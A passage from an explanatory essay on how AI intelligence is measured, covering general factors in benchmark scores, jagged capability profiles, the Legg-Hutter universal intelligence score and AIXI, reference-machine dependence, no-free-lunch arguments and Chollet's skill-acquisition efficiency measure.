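| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that the general factor rose while every company followed the same approach, training bigger models on more data, and fell once they began to specialise.

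The 64 percent comes from four models. Krakauer says that the standard significance test can't be applied to four models and four benchmarks, and treats the result as descriptive. Even that may give it too much weight, because four models' scores on four completely unrelated benchmarks would typically give a first component of roughly 60 percent by chance. The 64 percent is therefore almost no evidence about what happened after September 2024. The 75 percent that Haznitrama and colleagues found in 156 models is much better evidence about recent systems, and it doesn't look like a collapse.

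The evidence for the earlier part of the fall is stronger. With GPQA included, the first component's share drops from 92 percent in the second period to 77 percent in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer argues that steady progress over time can't explain this, because there is hardly any progress within six months. But the second period lasted 13 months and the third lasted six, and a longer period includes a wider range of ability, which raises correlations. The drop may be real, but seven models per period are too few to be sure. No second factor passed the significance test in any period where Krakauer could run it.

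After subtracting the general factor, Krakauer also finds that 7 of the 10 correlations between the five benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24, and infers that gains in one ability come at the expense of others. But the subtraction would produce negative correlations even if there were no such trade-offs. If we subtract each pupil's average mark from their individual marks, a pupil with a positive result in French must have a negative one in another subject. Similarly, when five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, as these do, the remainders must correlate at about −1/4 on average, whatever the models are like.

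The pairs that stay positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with postgraduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). This is some evidence of narrower abilities within the general one.

Krakauer relies most on the finding that adding the model DeepSeek V3 to the data rotates the first component by 6.4 degrees. That rotation is small, with a cosine of 0.994, so the old and new weights would rank the models in almost the same order.

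### Date, size and other confounds

Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, so in a sample that runs from 2019 to 2025, any two benchmarks will correlate strongly, even if they measure unrelated abilities. Height and vocabulary correlate in the same way among children aged 4 to 14. *Benchmark correlations*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and notes that those covering a wide range of model release dates tend to show higher correlations. Benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding, correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks of the same type (0.79).

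One remedy is to compare each model's scores with those expected for its release date. Krakauer fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, which accounts for 47 to 72 percent of the variance, and then analyses how far each score falls above or below the line. All the correlations stay positive. The first component's share of the variance falls from 90 to 77 percent on five benchmarks, and from 93 to 81 percent on four. Most of the general factor therefore remains, although a straight line is a crude correction, and release date doesn't capture the difference between large and small models, which companies often release on the same day.

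Model size is the other obvious possible explanation for the general factor. Kearns used 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 groups of questions from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, which range from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between the groups was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's number of parameters predicts. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62 to 49 percent of the total variance.

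In Burnell's data, size seems to matter more. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51, but it also correlated with the logarithm of model size at 0.70, and reasoning correlated with size at 0.51. The standard formula for the correlation between *x* and *y* among models of equal size *z* is

(*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏 *r*ᵧ𝓏) / √((1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²))

which gives 0.25. The same calculation takes the correlation between comprehension and next-word prediction from 0.43 to 0.14, and the one between reasoning and next-word prediction from 0.22 to about zero. These are rough figures from 29 models, but in that sample size could account for most of what the three factors had in common.

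Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. A standard factor analysis gave one factor with 72 percent of the shared variance. When Kearns built a model in which size feeds into the abilities, that factor split into two, with 41 and 36 percent. But this analysis also stretched the scores near the top and bottom of the scale, so that going from 90 to 99 percent counted for more than going from 50 to 90. With the stretched scores but no size term, the split was 41 and 37 percent. The split therefore came from the stretching, and adding size made almost no further difference. The number of factors, like a ranking by average, can depend on how the tests are scored.

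It also isn't clear that researchers should control for size. If bigger models are better at everything *because* they are bigger, then size is the kind of common cause that psychologists have spent a century looking for in people. Controlling for it to see whether a general factor remains would be like finding that *g* is brain size and then comparing only people with brains of equal size. But size would be an incomplete explanation. Even if we knew that a model improved at law and chemistry because it had more parameters, we wouldn't know whether one mechanism inside it had improved or many. Release date is different because it doesn't cause improvement itself, but only stands in for more computing power, more data and better methods.

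Overlapping training data is harder to remove. Most models learn from mostly the same internet text, so a subject well covered there will be easy for all of them. None of these studies corrects for this. Kearns used the same leaderboard as Ilić and Gignac, and it has a related problem, because many of its thousands of models are near-copies. Ilić and Gignac kept only about 15 percent of the models they started with.

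Companies also train their models for the tests. When they target the same well-known benchmarks, scores on those benchmarks rise together, so the general factor partly measures how hard a company trained for them. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, those models' scores would overstate their ability.

Saturated tests, by contrast, could by themselves make a general factor appear to weaken. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when differences in its scores no longer separate models of different ability. If one model scores 97 percent and another 98, the gap may come from a few mistakes in the answer key, and such scores won't correlate well with scores on other tests. Frontier models are now close to the ceiling on several of Krakauer's benchmarks,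 including MMLU. The paper proposes estimating ability from full transcripts of what a model did during the test, instead of from its score.

### One ability per model

Saturation also makes it hard to compare old and new models. They may never be tested on the same benchmark, because the new one is too hard for the old model and the old one is too easy for the new model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by "stitching" benchmarks together. If models from the years in between were tested on both benchmarks, their scores show how much harder the new one is.

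The method assumes that each model has one ability. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(*C*_m − *D*_b))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50 percent.

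Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to make the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty wouldn't change any prediction, so they fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

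On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts a score of σ(−1.6), or 17 percent, for GPT-4 and σ(2.6), or 93 percent, for GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully describe a model and that they chose one for simplicity. Their method therefore assumes a single dimension. The evidence for this assumption is that it predicts well, explaining an average of 81 percent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

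The Epoch Capabilities Index is a regularly updated version of the same method. Epoch AI currently uses 41 benchmarks and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Highly specialised models may get low scores even if they are very capable in their own field, and a system that can't be tested on at least four of the benchmarks gets no score. This rule excludes AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players but could do nothing else. Including a few dozen systems like it would greatly weaken the correlations, so part of the generality comes from the choice of which systems to include.

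According to Epoch AI, the index is linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection is right, because someone could stretch the top half of the scale, bend the S-shaped curves to match, and predict every score equally well. This would change the gaps between the models but not their order. The order also depends partly on choices about benchmarks, since splitting a benchmark into two halves roughly doubles its weight.

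### Claudiness

A one-number model's errors are also informative. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark. They also found that Google's Gemini models did better than predicted, and several Claude models worse, on a test that involves images.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines these leftovers more systematically, with a principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023. The first component had positive weights on the main benchmarks but explained only about half of the variance, far less than in Krakauer's five. The benchmarks were also more varied, including video, playing games and operating a computer. A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic work (carrying out long tasks by themselves) but bad at vision and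 advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

The pattern may be fading. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent models keep the advantage in software, but that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 score within one point of their general index on mathematics.

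Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a company that improves it gets better results on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that do everything, so companies pay to improve each one. The nearest human comparison is a school that teaches every subject well. Its pupils will do better than other pupils in every subject, even if learning history doesn't help them with chemistry.

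Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports the contingent world, although that data might improve other abilities too. A better test would use an unusual task that no company has trained for and check whether scores on it follow the general component. The picture puzzles come fairly close to such a task. Scores on them correlated at 0.09 with general performance, which also favours the contingent world, but the sample was only ten models.

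The abilities of AI systems probably depend partly on a general factor and partly on separate skills. Training models to predict the next word in ordinary web text improved their performance on many language tasks at once, which is hard to explain if every ability has to be developed separately.

### A strong factor and a jagged profile

AI models are much better at some tasks than others, although a high general factor might suggest otherwise. Researchers describe AI as jagged, meaning that it is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. The results from late 2026 illustrate this well.

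ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that test how well a system learns new rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles, while the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent.

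The same model did badly at judging research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked them to pick the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, Astra scored below chance. Its judgement may not be worse than guessing, since random guesses on 92 pairs will often score anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. But a system that had mastered this kind of judgement would score far above that range.

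The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent. This is very fast progress, but the model still falls short of a professional's standard on most of the projects.

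None of this contradicts a strong general factor, because correlations ignore averages. Suppose that three models and a person take two tests.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 75 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 30 |
| Person | 50 | 95 |

The two tests correlate perfectly among the models, so a single factor explains all of the variance. This general factor describes only how the models differ from one another. Jaggedness describes how they differ from people, and every model here is jagged. Model 3, for example, is 40 points ahead of the person on the first test and 65 points behind on the second. Adding the person to the sample changes the correlation from 1 to −0.55.

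Even with a strong general factor, how models compare can still vary from one benchmark to another. If one factor explains 75 percent of the variance in each benchmark, a model one standard deviation above average on the factor should score 0.87 standard deviations above average on any given benchmark, give or take 0.5, with about a 4 percent chance of scoring below average. Over 40 benchmarks, we should expect it to score below average on one or two. If the factor explained only 50 percent of the variance, as in people, we should expect about six.

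The choice of tests adds to the contrast. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks tend to attract attention when the top models do badly on them. ARC-AGI-3 became well known because it was easy for people and nearly impossible for AI. AI abilities will therefore look more jagged on the tasks people talk about than on all tasks, and smoother on the tasks companies train for.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds nine levels of human ability, from an average person to a committee of experts, to data on AI models. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on postgraduate science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single index can fit both patterns. On GPQA Diamond, a test of postgraduate science, a skilled generalist scores 22 percent and the best model 94.6 percent. The researchers replaced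 the single ability with four, which they named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question-answering. This version predicted held-back scores far better than the single-ability version.

The evidence for four abilities is weaker than the evidence against a single one. Only 6 percent of the table is filled in. The researchers got a stable answer only after adding the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, six of their ten runs put the best models above the average person on abstract puzzles, and the other four put them below.

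## Definitions of intelligence that do not refer to humans

The benchmarks and IQ tests discussed so far are based mostly on human abilities. Some researchers have instead tried to define intelligence without referring to humans, so that one scale could cover a fly, a chess program and an alien.

The best-known attempt comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Legg and Hutter found three common features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with its surroundings, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and surroundings. From these, they define an agent's intelligence as its ability to "achieve goals in a wide range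 of environments".

This leaves out some of what the 70 definitions contain. The psychologist Anne Anastasi's entry calls intelligence a composite of several functions, and ties it to survival and advancement within a particular culture. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's entry requires the best use of limited resources. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reject that requirement, on the grounds that a rat with human-level problem-solving wouldn't be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. (François Chollet later made efficient learning the centre of his own measure.)

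Legg and Hutter's single scale of intelligence comes from the formula they built on their summary. The summary itself does not imply that intelligence is a single quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence in almost the same words, and they reject the linear model.

### The formula

The formula assumes that an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. Chess and novel writing also fit this framework if the environment rewards good performance.

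An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It includes the task, because it determines what earns a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
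- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular general-purpose computer, called the *reference machine*.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the Legg-Hutter score.

Kolmogorov complexity measures how much pattern something has. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

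There are infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight in order to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that IQ tests do this too. If a test asks for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct answer is 10, which follows from the rule 2*k*. An answer of 58 is marked wrong, even though it follows from the rule 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, which also fits the first four numbers.

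The score ranks some simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random does badly. One that keeps a table of which action has produced the most reward after each observation does better, and one whose table also covers the previous step does better still. The chess computer Deep Blue ranks below both table-based agents because it can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank. They suggest that human brains may be so specialised for processing sensory input that some learning algorithms would rank close to us.

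### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described before he and Legg wrote down the formula. It works as follows:

1. Treat every computable environment as a hypothesis about where the agent might be, with a starting probability proportional to 2^(−K). A hypothesis that takes 2 bits to describe starts out eight times as likely as one that takes 5.
2. After each observation and reward, raise the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it well and lower the rest, using Bayes' rule.
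3. For every possible course of action, work out the expected future reward, averaged over all the hypotheses by their current probabilities.
4. Take the first action of the best course, and go back to step 2.

AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. If trying something new could reveal a way to get more reward later, the calculation in step 3 already counts that benefit.

AIXI, also called *Universal AI*, gets the top score because it maximises the sum that defines the score, but it isn't necessarily the best agent in each environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. Google's driving system starts with a lot of knowledge about roads, whereas AIXI would have to learn about them while driving.

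### A different reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. For example, suppose two environments have description lengths of 2 and 5 bits, and so weights of 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A gets a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and agent B gets 0.5 and 1. On a second machine, the two lengths are swapped.

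| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Score with lengths 2 and 5 | Score with lengths 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.156 | 0.266 |

A leads on the first machine and B leads on the second, although neither agent has changed.

The standard defence is the *invariance theorem*. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with an interpreter, so switching machines lengthens any description by at most the length of the interpreter. Legg and Hutter expect the interpreter to be short for reasonable machines, but they admit that switching machines can change how agents rank.

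The theorem gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose switching machines can change each length by up to *c* bits in either direction. In the worst case for A, every environment where A leads becomes *c* bits longer and every environment where B leads becomes *c* bits shorter. A is certain to stay ahead only if its weighted leads add up to more than 4^*c* times B's. In the table, A's lead is worth 0.5 × 1/4, or 0.125, and B's is worth 1 × 1/32, or 0.031. The ratio is exactly 4, so changing each length by one bit is enough for a tie. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that the constant is as large as an interpreter from one machine to the other. If the interpreter takes 100 bits, A needs an advantage of about 10⁶⁰ to 1.

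Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the choice of machine can badly impair an agent, although it does little harm in pure prediction. A predictor receives the right answer after every guess, so a poor starting assumption causes only a limited number of mistakes. An agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, so a poor starting assumption can stop it from ever trying the action that would correct that assumption.

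Leike and Hutter's main example is the *dogmatic prior*, which can make AIXI follow any computable rule of behaviour, however foolish. The prior comes from a reference machine that makes one particular environment very simple to describe. This environment is just like the ordinary mixture of possibilities as long as the agent obeys the rule, but if the agent ever breaks it, the reward is zero forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. If AIXI gives a 99 percent probability to hell as the punishment for disobedience, it will obey as long as it expects obedience to earn more than about 1 percent of the maximum reward. Because it never disobeys, it never finds out that hell doesn't exist. If the rule is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time, while random guessing would be right about half the time.

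An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. For any AIXI, there is a machine on which it scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. Any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

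Another of their theorems shows that no agent dominates another over all computable environments. If two agents behave differently, at some point they choose different actions. Some computable environment leads to that point, then gives the first agent the maximum reward forever for its choice and the second agent nothing. Another environment does the opposite. Each agent therefore beats the other in some environment, and their ranking depends on the weights given to the environments.

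### The search for a natural machine

An obvious way to exclude machines that reward doing nothing is to allow only natural ones. Markus Müller tried to identify these by how easily universal machines simulate one another. He modeled a random walk from machine to machine, in which shorter interpreters made a move more likely. A stable long-run distribution would have shown which machines are the most basic, but he found that none exists.

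Another idea is to allow only machines that have short interpreters to and from a standard one. Leike and Hutter object that someone must still choose the standard machine. Judging by their figures, the limit on interpreter length would also have to be very strict to exclude the dogmatic machine. If the agent will obey for any expected reward above 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The interpreter in the other direction has to include the dogma, but a dogma such as "do nothing" is very short.

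*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers the partial answer that any class of machines with good properties for learning must not allow arbitrary weights. This rules out some classes but doesn't determine which machine to use. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they reason about, and fixes one machine as the reference.

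Another approach is to accept only conclusions that hold on every machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) does this for a different question and describes it as normal practice in the mathematics of complexity. Applying it to the Legg-Hutter score would leave no rankings, because the order of any two agents that behave differently depends on the machine.

### No free lunch

An older objection is that general intelligence cannot exist. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published their "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all optimisation methods perform equally well when we average uniformly over every possible problem. Cullen Schaffer had earlier proved a similar result about learning to classify things, in which good performance on some problems is always offset by bad performance on others.

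For example, suppose a predictor sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and guesses the third. There are eight possible sequences. For each opening pair, one sequence ends in 0 and the other in 1, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. Every method therefore gets exactly four of the eight sequences right, whether it repeats the last bit or always switches it.

Now suppose the two simplest sequences, 000 and 111, have a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six have a weight of 1/12 each. "Repeat the last bit" is right on 000, 111, 011 and 100, which have a total weight of 2/3. "Always switch" is right on the other four, which have a total weight of 1/3. Once the weights are unequal, one method can be better than another.

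Legg and Hutter likewise reply that the theorems don't apply to their score because it doesn't average uniformly. The reply is correct, but it means the result depends heavily on the weights. If we gave the extra weight to 001 and 110 instead, "always switch" would win by the same margin. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a no-free-lunch result for a version of the score that uses finite machines, and argued that avoiding bias in the original requires restricting the choice of universal machine.

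### Should simple environments count for more?

One argument for giving simpler environments more weight is that most possible environments are noise with nothing to learn, so an equal average would mostly measure performance where intelligence is useless. Any reasonable measure has to favour environments with some pattern. If the list of environments is infinite, the weights must also shrink eventually, and description length is a principled basis for shrinking them.

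*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal is questionable because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, while the formula uses it to decide which environments count. The advice works well because our world has many simple regularities. Under the formula, however, an agent that prefers simple explanations scores well because the formula made simple environments common, so its high score is no evidence that the preference was wise.

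The weights also shrink extremely fast as environments become more complex. Suppose the shortest description of chess, with an opponent, takes 1,000 bits. Perfect play would then add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10⁻³⁰¹, to an agent's score. Losing a thousandth of the reward in a single puzzle with a 10-bit description would lower the score by about 10⁻⁶, which is 10²⁹⁵ times as much. Skill in law, medicine or running a company would also add almost nothing, because each is a very specific and complicated environment.

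Complicated environments still matter as a group because there are so many of them. An agent that did well in a large share of all 1,000-bit environments could raise its score noticeably. But hardly any of those environments resemble human work, so an agent could be far better than us at everything we do and gain almost nothing directly. It would score highly only if the same abilities also helped it with short abstract puzzles.

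### From definition to test

Nobody can calculate the Legg-Hutter score exactly, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that describes each environment. To find that program, we would have to check all the shorter ones, some of which run forever, and there is no general method for identifying those. AIXI is incomputable for the same reason. Legg and Hutter don't think this undermines their definition. They compare it to the definition of randomness, which is precise even though no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random.

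The score can be approximated, though, and researchers had started doing so before the formula existed. In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test, which asks for the next letter in a sequence. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The sequence c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14 and continues with d. They made complexity computable by counting a program's running time as well as its length. They also chose questions whose best answer is much simpler than any other, so the choice of machine matters less. People have taken the test, with reasonable results. Legg and Hutter complain that it is passive, since a test-taker only has to spot patterns, not explore or act.

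Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built an active test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. They generated random programs in BF, a tiny programming language with eight commands, and used each program as an environment. If coin tosses determine a program's bits, each extra bit halves the program's chance of being drawn. Simple environments therefore appear more often in the sample, so a plain average of an agent's rewards already gives them more weight. Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for too long and ran each of the others twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

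They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. After 100,000 rounds of interaction, the agents ranked in the order they had expected. From lowest to highest, these were a random agent, an agent that tracks which action has the highest average reward, three versions of Q-learning (a standard method), and an approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials, the AIXI approximation ranked lower because it learned slowly, while the others kept their order. The length of the test is therefore another choice that can change the ranking.

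The agents' order stayed much the same when the test used a different number of symbols or swapped the positions of the reward and the observation. This is the best evidence that the reference machine matters less in practice than in Leike and Hutter's theorems. But these were small changes to the only machine tested, and the agents were mostly successive improvements on the same idea. The result is therefore little help in ranking systems as different as a language model and an octopus.

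Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe planned a more ambitious, universal test that could measure the intelligence of people, animals, machines and even extraterrestrials. In *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, Insa Cabrera (2011) gave a prototype to people and a Q-learning program to see whether the test would place them correctly on the same scale. According to Legg and Veness, people did no better than the program, which does little more than keep a table of which actions have led to rewards in which situations.

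That result is awkward for a universal scale. Legg and Veness blame the test, whose worlds had only three, six or nine states and randomly generated patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. They may be right, but a test without human bias should contain abstract environments with no connection to human life, and we can't reject a result just because people did badly.

A recent paper, *Artificiality's First Exam*, proposes a variant of the C-test that uses a language model as the reference machine. This version would probably favor humans more than the original does. Language models learn from human writing, so whatever can be described briefly in human terms would tend to count as simple, and the choice of machine would reintroduce human concepts.

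### DeepMind's continuum of intelligence

The score is now used in forecasts about superintelligence (ASI). In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it to argue that machine intelligence lies on a continuum, with AIXI at the far end. They reason that, on a continuum, they don't need to say exactly where AGI stops and ASI begins, as long as the two are far apart.

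Genewein and colleagues' working definitions, however, refer to people. They define AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually all domains of human interest. They acknowledge that this standard shifts, because people can do more with better tools and education.

The report therefore uses two orderings, which may not agree. A system could go from AGI to ASI by improving on thousands of tasks that people care about, each of which has almost no weight in the Legg-Hutter score. Its score would probably rise too, because whatever made it better at those tasks would presumably help with simple puzzles. But this is a guess about how abilities correlate, like the guess that a good chess player will be good at law, and the formula provides no evidence for it.

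Whether scores form a continuum depends on the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to maximum reward forever or to none. If the machine gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight, every deterministic agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. The scale's zero is also odd, because an agent that always got as little reward as possible would need as much skill as AIXI to know what to avoid. Random behaviour is a more natural zero, but it can fall in the middle of the original scale, so a score twice as high doesn't mean twice the intelligence.

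Genewein and colleagues say they use the score to give their argument some formal grounding and don't take it literally. They say that real systems may have jagged abilities even if the score rises smoothly, and that AIXI should be compared with a training method rather than a finished model. They also accept that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. For anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest either restricting the set to tasks of current and future human interest or giving those tasks more weight. AIXI would lose many of its guarantees if the set were restricted.

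### Are all weightings arbitrary?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that no definition of this kind can work. They describe general intelligence as a "massively multidimensional matter of degree" and argue that weighting all possible goals and environments is as arbitrary as weighting types of task. They point out that people succeed only in a tiny range of environments. Almost all our plans would fail in interstellar space, in the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust. They think that judging a language model by how it copes in a desert without a power supply is as unfair as dolphins judging us by how well we echolocate. They doubt that anyone can remove this human bias without making arbitrary choices.

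The Legg-Hutter score is the most serious attempt to define intelligence without relying on human judgments about which tasks matter. It adds up an agent's performance across many environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. But how simple an environment is depends on the reference machine, the computer used to describe it, and nobody has found a natural choice. The mathematics therefore largely supports skeptics who doubt that intelligence can be defined without human judgment.

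The best reply is that weights can be reasonable without being unique. To measure the cost of living, statisticians must decide how much bread counts against rent. No single basket of goods is correct, and a pensioner and a student need different ones. Yet if nearly all prices rise by a tenth, the cost of living goes up under every sensible basket. Sensible weightings of cognitive tasks can likewise agree on which of two systems is more intelligent, and where they disagree, neither system is more intelligent overall. Leike and Hutter's theorems don't refute this, because their examples rely on weightings that nobody would defend, such as one that ranks doing nothing near the top.

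Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This ranking holds despite disagreement about weights, and they would need to explain why broader comparisons can never be as secure.

Another option is to keep a mathematical definition but give up the single scale. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) measures how many independent outputs a system can produce relative to the length of its description, so a giant table of memorised answers scores badly. Each score applies to a particular domain, such as arithmetic or chess, and the paper treats this as a correct feature of intelligence. Domains need no weights because their scores are never combined.

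Anyone who wants to combine them needs a reason to care about some tasks more than others, and computation theory doesn't provide one. In practice, people supply the reasons, so a usable overall scale will refer to humans after all, if only in the choice of test tasks.

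## Definitions of intelligence measured against humans

Many researchers deliberately define intelligence by comparison with humans. Humans are the only example of general intelligence that anyone has studied in detail, and psychologists have spent a century writing tests for them. People who ask about a machine's intelligence usually also want to know whether it could do what a person does.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

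The AI researcher François Chollet ties intelligence to learning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, but we can't infer this about a chess computer, because the person wasn't born knowing chess and must have learned it with abilities that work for other things too.

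Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a stated scope of tasks. Leaving out some detail, a system's score is the average, over all tasks in the scope, of

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The terms mean the following:

- *Value* is how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task.
- *Skill* is the level of performance that counts as solving it.
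- *Priors* are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training. Chollet measures this in bits, using the shortest program that solves the task.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information that the system meets in training, as a share of the solution's length. If a slow learner needs to see the same thing ten times, all ten count.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that is still missing if we combine what the system started with and the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

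Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with labelled numbers. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits these training examples is that positive numbers are "true", but the test includes −0.1, which is also "true". The task has some generalisation difficulty because this rule fails on the test.

Suppose the shortest good solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and two systems both learn to solve it. Each starts with 200 of the bits, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for both. The first system needs 300 bits of experience, so it scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.8. The second needs 800 bits, so it scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.4. By this measure, the first is twice as intelligent on this task, though both end up equally skilled. A system with the whole solution built in would score zero, because it would have nothing left to generalise.

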